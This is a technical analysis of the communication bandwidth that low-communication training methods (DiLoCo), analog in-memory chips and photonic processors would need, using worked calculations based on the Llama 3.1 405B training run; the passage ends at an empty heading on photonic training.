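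Suppose one weight starts at 1.0, and two groups finish the round with 0.8 and 0.6. The weight fell by 0.2 in one group and 0.4 in the other, an average of 0.3. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.7, but this method did poorly in experiments by Douillard, Feng and colleagues. DiLoCo's outer optimizer instead treats the 0.3 as if it were a gradient and adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum.

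### The saving at 100 steps

Suppose Meta had divided the GPUs for its Llama run between several sites, and each site first combined its own gradients. With four-byte numbers and an all-reduce factor of two, each site would have to send about 3.2 terabytes per exchange. Exchanging at every 6.2-second step would need 520 GB/s, or 4.2 terabits per second. Exchanging every 100 steps would spread the same 3.2 terabytes over 620 seconds and need 5.2 GB/s, or 42 gigabits per second. With H steps between exchanges, the ratio for a single replica's gradient traffic falls from b/(3T) to b/(3TH), here from 10 bytes per million operations to 0.1.

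This hundredfold saving applies to the average bandwidth. In basic DiLoCo, the groups stop computing until the exchange is finished. On a link of 42 gigabits per second, they would wait 620 seconds after every 620 seconds of computing, so the run would take twice as long. To keep the wait to 5% of the computing time, the link would have to be twenty times as fast. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises each at a different step while training continues, which brings the required peak bandwidth close to the average.

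DiLoCo doesn't change the traffic inside each group. Llama's GPUs would still exchange activations at 43 GB/s, so the average traffic leaving each GPU would fall only from 47 to 43 GB/s. Nearly all of the reduction is on the links between sites, which proposals to cap bandwidth between groups of chips would restrict.

### Results from 150 million to 12 billion parameters

Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60 million to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million parameters and synchronised every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same computation and data, but communicated 500 times as much. A single group that ran eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but took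 eight times as long.

Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut communication to a twentieth and raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Adding groups helped less and less. Perplexity was 14.91 with 16 groups and 14.96 with 64, although the 64 groups used four times as much computation. The researchers listed this and the small size of their models as limitations of the method. They guessed that larger models would suffer less from averaging but had not tested it.

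Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) then derived scaling laws for DiLoCo, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training budget, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) also report that results are predictable and improve with larger models, larger batches and more text.

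With Decoupled DiLoCo, groups no longer have to wait for each other. A central program, running on ordinary processors, collects weights from whichever groups are ready, applies the outer optimizer and sends back the result. It handles one of 24 fragments of the weights at each step, so each fragment is updated every 24 steps. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model of five billion parameters on a trillion tokens with eight groups. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data parallelism. They found comparable performance for models of up to nine billion parameters, and for mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

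*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a blog post, describes the largest test for which Google DeepMind gives a measured network speed. The team trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The post reports that the run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation, presumably over the same slow links, since a single cluster would not have to wait for them.

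| Test | Model | Groups | Communication between groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard, Feng and colleagues | 150 million parameters | 8 | All weights every 500 steps | Perplexity 15.02, against 15.30 for data parallelism |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues | 5 billion parameters | 8 | Each fragment every 24 steps | Text score 69.8, against 70.1 |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues | 9 billion parameters | 8 | Each fragment every 24 steps | Comparable scores |
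| Douillard | 12 billion parameters | 4 regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation |

Douillard's post also gives a simulated bandwidth requirement of 0.84 gigabits per second with eight data centres, compared with 198 for data parallelism. Synchronising every 24 steps explains a factor of 24, and the remaining factor of about ten is presumably because data parallelism has so little time to finish each exchange. A second chart in the post, on chip failures, shows Decoupled DiLoCo doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 27% for a conventional system. Douillard, Rush and colleagues give the same 27% for a system that cannot carry on with fewer chips when some fail. A conventional system that can do so reaches 58%.

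Other researchers have trained models with less communication. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, FlexDeMo, reached a validation loss (the error on text held back from training) similar to that of full gradient synchronisation and ran substantially faster. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite Covenant-72B, a 2026 project by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, whose title describes pre-training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. That is six times the size of Google DeepMind's model, but size alone does not show that the method preserved quality.

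### How far the tests are from the largest runs

The gap between these tests and a frontier run is larger in computation than in parameter count, because large models also train on more text. At six operations per parameter per token, the five-billion-parameter model required about 3 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training required over 120 times as many, and Llama 3.1 405B almost 1,300 times as many. The 12-billion-parameter model would have had to train on more than 50 trillion tokens, over three times DeepSeek-V3's dataset, to match DeepSeek-V3's operation count. Both comparison models date from 2024, so the gap to the largest runs of 2026 is probably wider.

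Douillard, Rush and colleagues also used far fewer chips than the largest AI companies have. They trained on the order of a thousand physical chips and only simulated failures at the scale of millions. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues themselves cite a 2026 paper by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues on training with 100,000 GPUs.

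There is reason to expect DiLoCo to close part of this gap. Its results have held up as models grew from 150 million parameters to nine billion, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues argue that it compares best with data parallelism at larger scales, where reduced communication matters most. Bandwidth does not look like an obstacle either. Llama is 34 times as large as the model Google DeepMind trained across regions, but the 42 gigabits per second calculated for it is about ten times what DeepMind used.

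The tests leave open how much quality a model would lose if a developer used a thousand times as much computation. A difference of 0.3 points on a benchmark average is within the noise for a five-billion-parameter model, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues treat such differences as noise. For a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars, even a small loss of efficiency could cost more than building faster links. Most of the evidence also covers eight or fewer groups of chips, so a frontier run would need very large groups, each with fast links inside, to stay within the tested range.

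DiLoCo also makes it easier to train on a mix of chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two types of Google's tensor processing units, whose slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and also added artificial speed differences. When every exchange waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When the central program waited for only one group, the chips stayed fully busy, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short wait so that more groups could join each exchange raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0, and the chips still had no idle time.

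DiLoCo doesn't require the groups to compute in the same way, so a photonic group and a digital group could in principle train one model together. Each group would need to read out its weights precisely enough to subtract the old values from the new, and to load the updated weights at the start of the next round.

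## Analog in-memory training: weights that cannot easily be copied

Data parallelism, which caused all of the gradient traffic in the Llama run, needs identical copies of the model, and DiLoCo needs them at the start of every round. Analog in-memory cores make these copies slowly and inexactly because they store weights as conductances rather than bits. Whether an analog run would need the same traffic depends largely on how its chips update their weights.

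### Updating a layer without writing out its gradient

A crossbar uses Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws to multiply input voltages by the weights it stores as conductances. If a layer's weights form an N × N matrix, N voltages go in, N currents come out, and all N² multiplications happen at once.

The update starts from two vectors per token: the activations that entered the layer and the errors (activation gradients) that came back to it. A token's gradient for each weight is one activation times one error, so activations (1, 2) and errors (3, 5) give the four entries 3, 5, 6 and 10. For an N × N weight matrix, a digital chip computes all N² products for every token, sums them over the batch and stores the resulting matrix in memory. A batch of B tokens takes on the order of BN² operations.

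Gokmen and Vlasov (2016), in *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, proposed a way to avoid writing out the matrix. Their circuit turns each activation and each error into a random stream of voltage pulses, with more pulses for larger numbers. The activation streams run along the rows of the crossbar and the error streams along the columns. A single pulse has half the voltage needed to change a device, so a conductance changes only where a row pulse and a column pulse coincide. For example, if each stream has ten time slots, the activation is 0.6 and the error is 0.5, the pulses coincide in about three slots. If each coincidence changes the weight by 0.001, the weight changes by about 0.003, in proportion to 0.6 × 0.5.

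All the devices respond at the same time, so the update takes as long for a small array as for a large one. Gokmen and Vlasov calculated 20 nanoseconds for an array of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. For an N by N array, the circuit generates only 2N pulse streams per token, so the work for a batch of B tokens is on the order of BN instead of BN². At N = 4,096, that means 8,192 streams per token in place of 16.8 million products.

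They simulated this method on a network of about 235,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, and with ten time slots it did as well as ordinary training. The method tolerated random variation in the size of individual steps with a standard deviation of up to 150% of the average, but any systematic difference between upward and downward steps had to stay within about 5%.

In analog in-memory training, each device applies its own entry of the gradient directly as a change in conductance. The gradient never exists as a list of numbers, so an all-reduce between chips would have nothing to average.

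### Why replicas drift apart

*On the Convergence Theory of Pipeline Gradient-based Analog In-memory Training* (Wu, Xiao et al., 2024) calls data parallelism "unrealistic" for this hardware because copying weights is resource-intensive and prone to error. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (Wu, Rasch et al., 2024) explains that the number of pulses is proportional to the size of the change, and that training makes small changes while copying makes large ones. With steps of 0.001, an update of 0.003 takes three pulses, but changing a weight from −0.2 to 0.3 takes 500. The coincidence method doesn't help much, because it writes outer products of two vectors, and an arbitrary N × N matrix can require up to N of them.

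*Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory* (Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2020) uses a prototype chip with 3 million phase-change devices, each a speck of alloy that conducts better as more of it crystallises. To set a device to a given value, the chip sends a pulse, checks the result and tries again if needed, making up to 20 attempts of about 2.5 microseconds each. It handles one device at a time, so a single attempt on every device would take 7.5 seconds and 20 attempts on each would take 150 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for the whole training step in the Llama run. A commercial chip would presumably write many devices in parallel, so these times reflect the prototype more than the technology's limits.

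Digital replicas need copying only once, because identical updates keep identical weights identical. Analog replicas would need it repeatedly. Wu, Xiao and colleagues model the update as

new weight = w + Δ − |Δ| × w/τ,

where w is the old weight, Δ is the intended change and τ is a constant of the hardware. The last term is a bias that digital chips do not have. With τ = 0.9, the default in their simulations, and a weight of 0.45, an intended change of +0.01 raises the weight by only 0.005. An intended change of −0.01 then lowers it by 0.015. The two changes should cancel, but the weight ends at 0.44.

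Gradients vary randomly between batches, so a weight keeps receiving small pushes in both directions even when it is already at its best value. The bias pulls it towards zero with each push. Wu, Rasch and colleagues prove that this leaves an error that further training cannot remove. The Tiki-Taka algorithm can remove it, at least for a simplified type of device. It averages recent gradients in a second analog array and transfers the result to the main array from time to time. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) also uses several arrays, but to make up for devices that can only change in coarse steps.

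These methods improve the training of a single copy of the model, but they don't make two copies identical. Devices differ (Wu, Xiao and colleagues simulate variation of 30%), so replicas that received the same pulses would still end up with different weights.

### Sending vectors instead of gradients

Since an analog update needs only the two vectors per token, replicas could send each other those vectors and apply every update themselves. *Distributed Machine Learning via Sufficient Factor Broadcasting* (2015) describes this approach for digital clusters, where machines broadcast the vectors and rebuild the gradient matrix locally. In an example from *Poseidon* (2015), four machines trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with a batch size of 256. For two layers with dimensions of 4,096, they exchanged 18.9 million numbers, compared with 134.2 million for full matrices. The method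 loses no precision on digital hardware, according to *Expediting Distributed DNN Training with Device Topology-Aware Graph Deployment* (2023), although the early systems could use it only for layers that do a plain matrix multiplication.

The saving disappears when each replica processes many tokens per step. A replica that processes T tokens has T activation vectors and T error vectors for each layer, or 2NT numbers, while the gradient has N² numbers regardless of T. The vectors are therefore smaller only if T is below N/2, which is 2,048 tokens for N = 4,096. Each replica in the Llama run processed 131,072 tokens per step, so the vectors would contain 64 times as many numbers as the gradient for N = 4,096, and 16 times as many for Llama's actual width of 16,384.

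Dividing the batch among more replicas would not solve this. Every replica has to apply the update for the whole batch, so it must receive the vectors for all 16.8 million tokens except its own share. At a width of 16,384, that is about 2,000 times as many numbers as the gradient contains. In an all-reduce, a device sends at most twice the size of the gradient. Exchanging vectors also does not correct the drift between analog replicas, so they would still have to copy weights occasionally.

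### The asynchronous pipeline

Wu, Xiao and colleagues propose using pipeline parallelism alone, without replicas. Each analog chip, or group of chips, keeps its own layers for the whole run, so no weights need copying.

In a synchronous pipeline, the stages process a batch in portions, and all of them wait for the last portion before the weights change. Some stages are idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With M stages and B portions, each stage is busy for B/(M + B − 1) of the time, which is 57% for four stages and four portions. In an asynchronous pipeline, a stage updates its weights as soon as the errors for one portion come back, and new portions keep arriving, so every stage is always busy.

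However, the weights change while a portion is still moving through the pipeline. In a pipeline of eight stages, the first stage makes seven updates between sending a portion's activations and receiving its errors. The activations come from old weights and the errors from newer ones, so their product is not a true gradient. Digital systems can store the old weights until the errors arrive, but analog chips would again have to copy the weights to do this.

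Wu, Xiao and colleagues prove that the extra training samples an asynchronous pipeline needs become a smaller share of the total as training becomes more accurate. Let ε be the remaining error above the floor set by the update bias. The number of samples needed to reach ε grows in proportion to 1/ε² for both synchronous and asynchronous pipelines, and the asynchronous one adds a term proportional to 1/ε. Reducing ε to a tenth makes the main term 100 times as large but the extra term only ten times as large. The proof covers networks of linear layers and smooth activation functions, which are much simpler than language models.

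They then simulated training a network called ResNet34 on small photographs, dividing it among one to 16 accelerators. The speed-up was proportional to the number of accelerators up to eight but fell short of that at 12 and 16. They attribute the shortfall to an error term that grows with the cube of the number of stages and shrinks as the number of updates rises. With one stage for each of Llama's 126 layers, the cubic factor would be almost 4,000 times as large as with eight stages. The error term is an upper limit from a proof, not a prediction, but its growth makes a linear speed-up over eight accelerators weak evidence about a pipeline of hundreds.

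In another test, the smaller ResNet10 reached 93% accuracy 5.66 times as fast with an asynchronous analog pipeline as with no pipelining. Its final accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 94.25% for the same pipeline on digital hardware. Only the last of the six stages was analog.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues simulated both the analog devices and the pipeline on one GPU, and they list the lack of real hardware as a limitation. They calculated the speed-ups by counting how many passes through the data each method needed and converting these into clock cycles with the formula for how busy the stages are. The synchronous pipeline's reported speed-up of 3.69 is exactly what the formula gives for six stages and eight portions. The conversion assumes that the stages have equal work and ignores communication time. The results therefore support the claim that training still converges with outdated weights,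 but they are not evidence that real links could keep up.

### One pipeline for a whole training run

In this design, stages communicate only with their neighbours, sending activations forward and errors back. Wu, Xiao and colleagues point out that the traffic per stage doesn't grow as the pipeline gets longer. It does grow with how fast text goes through, and without replicas all the text has to go through one pipeline.

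The Llama run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations correspond to 15.6 trillion tokens. A single pipeline would have to process 2 million tokens per second to finish in 90 days. Each token's activations are 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so about 66 GB/s would cross every boundary in each direction. The boundaries in the Llama run averaged only 1.4 GB/s for both directions together because Meta ran 128 pipelines in parallel. With the same number of stages, the analog run would send the same number of bytes per token and per operation, but across fewer boundaries.

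A bandwidth of 66 GB/s is more than an H100's 50 GB/s network link can carry, but newer links, or several links side by side, could easily carry it. The arrays might be fast enough too. In Gokmen and Vlasov's design, reading the currents takes 80 nanoseconds. With one reading in the forward pass, one in the backward pass and 20 nanoseconds for the update, an array could process about 5.6 million tokens per second. This estimate leaves out attention, which multiplies activations by other activations instead of by stored weights. Xu and colleagues note that crossbars do not naturally speed up parts of attention, so digital circuits would have to handle those parts at the same speed.

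The larger problem is capacity. The prototype that Nandakumar and colleagues used stores each weight as the difference between two devices, so its 3 million devices hold 1.5 million weights. One layer of Llama 3.1 405B has about 3.2 billion weights and would need over 2,100 such chips, and the whole model would need 270,000.

Splitting a layer among so many chips creates traffic inside the layer. If each chip holds a block of 1,225 by 1,225 weights, it receives 1,225 inputs in the forward pass and passes them to the next chip that needs them. It also adds its 1,225 partial results to running totals and passes those on. The backward pass does the same in the other direction. At two bytes per number, each chip sends 9.8 kilobytes per token.

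| | Llama 3.1 405B, tensor parallelism on H100s | One analog pipeline, prototype-sized chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing a layer | 8 | about 2,100 |
| Traffic per chip | 43 GB/s | 20 GB/s |
| Traffic within one layer | 0.3 TB/s | 42 TB/s |
| Bytes per million operations | 109 | about 1,100 |

The analog figures are calculated from the prototype's published capacity and the block layout above, and nobody has measured them. The two totals for a layer are not directly comparable, because the 0.3 TB/s is for one eight-GPU server, which holds eight layers in one of 128 replicas. Bytes per operation are the fairer comparison, and the analog chips need ten times as many.

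The ratio falls with the square root of capacity, so a chip with 150 million weights, 100 times as many as the research prototype, would match the H100s. Gokmen and Vlasov expected their design to handle networks of about a billion weights, and at that capacity four chips could hold a layer. Manufacturers could also put many chips in one package, which would keep much of the traffic off the external links.

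All this traffic would still be digital. In Gokmen and Vlasov's design, converters at the edge of each array turn the currents into bits, and digital circuits process those bits before anything leaves the chip. The converters could also reduce the traffic. Wu, Xiao and colleagues simulated eight-bit inputs and outputs, and sending activations at that precision would halve the 66 GB/s.

### Hybrid designs bring the gradient back

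Nandakumar and colleagues chose a different compromise, in which crossbars do the multiplications for the forward and backward passes and a digital unit computes the weight updates. The unit adds up the updates in a memory with one high-precision number per weight. When the sum for a weight exceeds the average effect of one pulse, the unit sends a pulse and subtracts that amount from the sum. In their experiment, one pulse changed a weight by 0.096 on average. If a weight received three updates of 0.04, the sum would reach 0.12 after the third, the unit would send one pulse, and 0.024 would remain in the sum.

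They trained a network of 198,760 weights on handwritten digits this way, with the weights stored on the prototype chip. It classified 97.73% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.30% for a fully digital version. The chip read its devices one at a time, so the experiment tested noisy storage and updating but not fast multiplication. From circuit designs, the researchers estimated that a complete hybrid chip would use 173 times less energy on this task than a 32-bit digital chip, and 23 times less than a digital chip with low-precision arithmetic. Digital weight updates would account for three-quarters of the hybrid chip's energy use.

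The digital memory has to be as large as the model, which gives up part of the advantage of storing weights in the crossbar. But it lets developers use large batches and modern optimizers. They can also exchange gradients again, because the updates are now ordinary numbers that an all-reduce can average. A hybrid replica would send the same gradient as a GPU replica, and the digital ratio of b/(3T) would apply unchanged.

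More recent work favours the hybrid approach for language models. In their 2026 simulations, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues kept the gradient digital because it is the part of training most sensitive to rounding. Contributions to the gradient from different tokens largely cancel. If one is +10.0 and another is −9.9, their sum is 0.1, and rounding errors in the two large numbers can easily exceed that. In a digital test, storing weights or activations in eight bits barely changed the final error, but storing gradients in eight bits ruined training.

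Wu, Gokmen and colleagues found that the original training method from Nandakumar and colleagues, which uses a simple optimizer, failed on language models of every size they tried. Their version adds a modern optimizer, better scaling of the converters and a better mapping of weights to conductances. Doubling the number of parameters cut its error by 14.8%, compared with 15.2% for digital training, so the gap between the two did not close as models grew. They ran most of these tests only once and did not model the energy or chip area of the converters, which had a demanding precision of 16 bits at the input and nine at the output.

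Hybrid replicas would still drift apart, because the pulses that change the conductances remain inexact. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues rely on feedback to limit the damage. The next gradient is computed from the actual weights, so training can correct some earlier errors. That feedback would be weaker with several replicas, because each replica would apply the average gradient, which reflects the replicas' average error rather than its own.

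Replicas would therefore need to reset their weights to common values from time to time. A reset would take 150 seconds at the prototype's worst-case speed, which is far too long to repeat at every 6.2-second step. Resetting once every 100 steps, as in the DiLoCo example, would add about a quarter to the computing time. So methods that synchronise rarely, though designed to save bandwidth, may suit analog hardware better than ordinary data parallelism does.

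### The size of the experiments

Most studies of repeated analog training steps have used models with at most a few million parameters, according to Wu, Gokmen and colleagues. Studies of models with tens of millions either adjusted an already trained model or assumed precise control over the weights. Work on new devices often starts at a much smaller scale. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) describes training with a simulated 64-by-10 array, which required shrinking images of digits to eight by eight pixels.

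| Study | Model | Analog hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* | 640 weights, digits | Simulated from a calibrated device model | 95.3% correct at the end, against about 96.1% for digital |
| Nandakumar and colleagues | 198,760 weights, digits | Weights on a real chip | 97.7% correct, against 98.3% |
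| Wu, Xiao and colleagues | ResNet10, photographs | One stage of six, simulated | 93.6% correct, against 94.25% |
| Wu, Gokmen and colleagues | Up to 123.6 million parameters, text | Simulated | Higher error than digital at every size |

Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,300 times as many parameters as the largest simulated model in the table, and two million times as many as the network whose weights were on a real chip. The small experiments show that noisy conductances can support training, but not which division of work a developer would choose at Llama's scale. That choice determines whether the links would carry gradients, as in a digital run, or only activations and errors.

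## Photonic processors with digital memory and digital links

An analog in-memory core keeps a model's weights in the same components that multiply by them, which is why its replicas drift apart. Lightmatter's photonic processor keeps the weights in ordinary digital memory and loads them into the core when needed. The company's engineers published the design in *Nature* in April 2025, according to its timeline, *Building What Comes Next*.

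### From memory to light and back

The processor has four photonic cores and two digital control chips. Each core multiplies a list of 128 inputs by a 128-by-128 block of weights, in these steps:

1. Digital circuits read the inputs and weights from memory. They divide the inputs by the largest one, so that all of them lie between −1 and 1, and do the same for each row of weights. They keep the divisors, which engineers call scales.
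2. DACs turn the scaled inputs into voltages, and these set the brightness of beams of light.
3. The chip spreads each beam across the rows of the core, where detectors turn the light into electrical currents.
4. Circuits in each row adjust every current according to its weight and add the currents together.
5. An amplifier strengthens the total, and an ADC turns it into a digital number.
6. Digital circuits undo the amplification, multiply by the scales and write the result to memory.

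*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) classifies the design as one in which light broadcasts the data and electronic circuits do the weighting and accumulation. According to Zhu and colleagues, electrical circuits can change weights without the delay of reprogramming optical elements that hold a weight, which can take from 10 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds.

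The amplifier reduces the rounding error introduced by the ADC. Suppose two of the 128 inputs are 8 and 2, the others are zero, and the matching weights are 0.3 and 0.1. The correct answer is 2.6. After scaling, the core multiplies (1, 0.25) by (1, 0.33) and gets 1.083. A sum of 128 scaled products can range from −128 to 128, so an ADC with 256 steps would need steps of 1 to cover every possible sum. It would record 1.083 as 1, giving a final answer of 2.4. If the amplifier multiplies the signal by ten, the ADC records 10.83 as 11, and the answer is 2.64. Any sum above 12.8 now exceeds the ADC's range, but such sums are rare. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues calculate that with random inputs and weights, 99.7% of sums of this length lie within about 11 of zero.

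### What the processor has run

Lightmatter reports that its processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. Four cores would reach that speed if each finished one block per nanosecond and a multiplication with its addition counted as one operation. Counting them separately, as in the Llama calculation, gives 131 trillion, about a third of what each of Meta's H100s sustained. This overstates the photonic processor's relative speed, because the H100 figure is an average over a real training run and 65.5 trillion appears to be a peak.

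Lightmatter's processor uses what the company calls 16-bit adaptive block floating point, a number format in which each block of 128 numbers shares one scale. The processor ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (a language model) and a DeepMind algorithm that plays Atari games, without retraining to suit the hardware. According to the 2025 review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing*, ResNet correctly classified 79.3% to 79.7% of the photographs in the ImageNet test, and a very small version of BERT scored 83.2% on film reviews. Lightmatter says accuracy approached that of 32-bit digital systems. All of these tests ran trained models, and the company reports no training on the processor.

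The processor sits on a PCI Express card, as many GPUs do. A server holds up to eight of these cards alongside two Intel processors. Programmers use the standard software packages PyTorch and TensorFlow. An ADC converts data to ordinary digital form before it leaves the card.

### What conversion costs

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues collected published figures for the energy use and area of DACs, amplifiers and ADCs. The table applies their midpoint figures to eight-bit numbers, for one channel with one input and one output.

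| | 1 billion values per second | 10 billion values per second |
|---|---|---|
| DAC | 4 milliwatts | 41 milliwatts |
| Amplifier | 30 milliwatts | 30 milliwatts |
| ADC | 4 milliwatts | 128 milliwatts |
| Energy per value | 38 picojoules | 20 picojoules |
| Chip area of all three | 0.18 mm² | 0.31 mm² |

A large core spreads the conversion energy over many multiplications. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, each pass through a channel serves 100 multiplications, so at the lower speed conversion uses about 0.4 picojoules per multiplication. With four inputs and four outputs, it uses over 9 picojoules.

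A photonic core is hard to make both large and fast. In one common design, each tiny ring-shaped filter applies a weight to one colour of light. Faster signals occupy a wider band of colours, so fewer signals fit in the available bandwidth. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that 100 inputs at a billion values per second need about one terahertz of optical bandwidth, roughly what such a ring offers. At ten billion values per second, the same bandwidth would serve ten inputs, and the conversion overhead per multiplication would be about five times as high.

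Light also fades as it passes through a chip. In *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026) conclude that these losses limit a practical core to about four by four, and propose tiling many small cores that regenerate the signal at each boundary. That limit looks too strict for photonics in general, since engineers have built 64 by 64 optical cores, and Lightmatter's are larger.

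Area is as much of a problem as energy. For a 100-by-100 ring core at the lower speed, the lasers, modulators, detectors, amplifiers and converters would take up about 33 mm² and the weights only 9 mm². Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put Lightmatter's processor at 0.81 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9.76 trillion for IBM's Hermes, an electronic analog in-memory chip.

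Better designs could change this ranking. Lightening-Transformer, which reuses each converted value many times, was more energy-efficient than NVIDIA's B200 in simulations by Zhu and colleagues. *A Mixed-Signal Photonic SRAM-based High-Speed Energy-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* (2025) proposes an ADC with optical parts that uses 2.32 picojoules per conversion at eight billion conversions per second. That is about a fifth of the energy implied by the table's last column. The comparison holds only if the two have the same resolution, because each extra bit doubles the energy.

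### Slicing numbers to get more precision

An eight-bit number needs 256 distinguishable levels of light, compared with 16 for a four-bit number. *Scaling Analog Photonic Accelerators for Byte-Size, Integer General Matrix Multiply (GEMM) Kernels* (Alo, Vatsavai and Thakkar, 2024) cites an analysis in which a core did 44 by 44 multiplications in parallel with four-bit numbers but only one with eight-bit numbers. The paper also cites evidence that training needs at least eight bits for the numbers it multiplies and 16 for running sums.

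Designers therefore slice each number into smaller ones. To multiply 83 by 57 with four-bit hardware, a chip writes 83 as 5 × 16 + 3 and 57 as 3 × 16 + 9. The core calculates 5 × 3, 5 × 9, 3 × 3 and 3 × 9, and digital circuits combine the results:

15 × 256 + (45 + 9) × 16 + 27 = 4,731.

Splitting each number into two slices turns one multiplication into four, each with its own result to convert, store and add. Four slices require 16 multiplications, so the work grows with the square of the number of slices. The conversions can be coarser, which saves some of the added energy, but Alo and colleagues argue that the overhead still reduces the advantage of using light. Their design adds up the slices in analog form inside the core and converts once at the end.

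Gong, Zhang and colleagues (*LightMat-HP*, 2026) tested slicing on a multiplier built from a commercial laser, two modulators and a detector. Its average error was 7.8% for three-bit numbers and 16.3% for seven-bit numbers. The converters had 12 and 14 bits of resolution, so the errors came from noise and distortion in the analog parts, and finer converters would not have helped. The team then sliced larger numbers into pieces of four or five bits and added the products digitally. Sums of up to 1,024 products came within 0.75% of the 32-bit digital result, partly because random errors in opposite directions cancel.

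### Why the results return to digital memory

A training device has to store each layer's activations until the errors come back, and the weights for the whole run. According to *AI-on-Chip Systems*, a 2026 overview, no commercially scalable optical memory matches electronic memory in density, retention and endurance. Lightmatter's four cores together hold 65,536 weights at a time, so a single pass through Llama 3.1 405B would require reloading all four about six million times.

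Storing the weights in the optical components would avoid the reloading, as it does in analog in-memory cores, but training would wear out many of the available materials. Jahannia and colleagues put the life of phase-change weights at 1 million to 100 million write cycles. A core that loaded a new block every microsecond would reach that limit in 1 to 100 seconds.

Noise is another reason to convert. Each output of a layer as wide as Llama's is a sum of 16,384 products, and a core with 128 inputs must calculate it in 128 parts. If the chip passed a running total along in analog form, each stage could add noise. Gong and colleagues chose to add the parts digitally because results pick up no more noise after conversion and because digital logic adds efficiently.

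The rest of the training step mostly suits digital circuits. Between matrix multiplications, a network applies non-linear functions, without which successive layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania have built a chip that computes such functions with light and hope to use it for training, but photonic processors usually compute them electronically. The optimizer update involves no large matrix multiplication for light to speed up. It also needs precise gradients, which is why Wu, Gokmen and colleagues kept this step digital.

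Because these photonic processors store weights as bits in ordinary memory, replicas of a model can stay identical, and developers could divide a model among devices as they do on GPUs, with the same communication volume. Lightmatter's processor would need less bandwidth than an H100 for tensor parallelism in the Llama layout, about 14 GB/s compared with 43 GB/s, only because it calculates more slowly.

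### A core ten times faster on the same links

Each step of the Llama run on H100s took 6.2 seconds. At the 370 GB/s that links inside a server reach in practice, the 271 GB of tensor traffic would take about 0.7 seconds, leaving 5.5 seconds for everything else. If a future photonic device replaced the H100s and calculated ten times as fast, with the same memory and links, it would cut the 5.5 seconds to 0.55 but leave the 0.7 unchanged.

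| Device | Calculation | Tensor exchange | Waiting for gradients | Step | Speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5.5 s | 0.7 s | none | 6.2 s | 1 |
| Ten times faster, gradients sent in the background | 0.55 s | 0.7 s | none | 1.3 s | 4.8 |
| Ten times faster, calculation stops for gradients | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 0.5 s | 1.7 s | 3.6 |
| Only matrix multiplications ten times faster, gradients sent in the background | 2.0 s | 0.7 s | none | 2.8 s | 2.3 |

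The links would therefore cut the device's speed by between half and two-thirds. (The third row assumes that the H100s also stopped for half a second to exchange gradients, so they spent less of each step calculating.) With links four times as fast, like those of NVIDIA's Rubin, the device would run about 8.5 times as fast as the H100 if it sent gradients in the background.

The last row is probably closer to what a photonic core could do, because the core speeds up only part of the work. Alo and colleagues report that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of execution cycles in training. If the other 30% stays on digital circuits no faster than the H100's, the device runs at 2.3 times the H100's speed, and infinitely fast links would raise that only to about three times. The share may differ for a large language model on an H100, but the bandwidth a photonic device needs depends on how fast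 the whole device completes a training step, so an estimate based on the core's advertised speed alone would be too high.

Waiting also uses more energy in a photonic device than in a digital one because, as Jahannia and colleagues point out, the lasers stay on while the core is idle. In the second row, the core calculates for about 43% of the step, so the lasers use 2.3 times as much energy per step as they would without the wait. Developers of photonic hardware therefore have another reason to want faster links.

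### Photonic systems that have trained models

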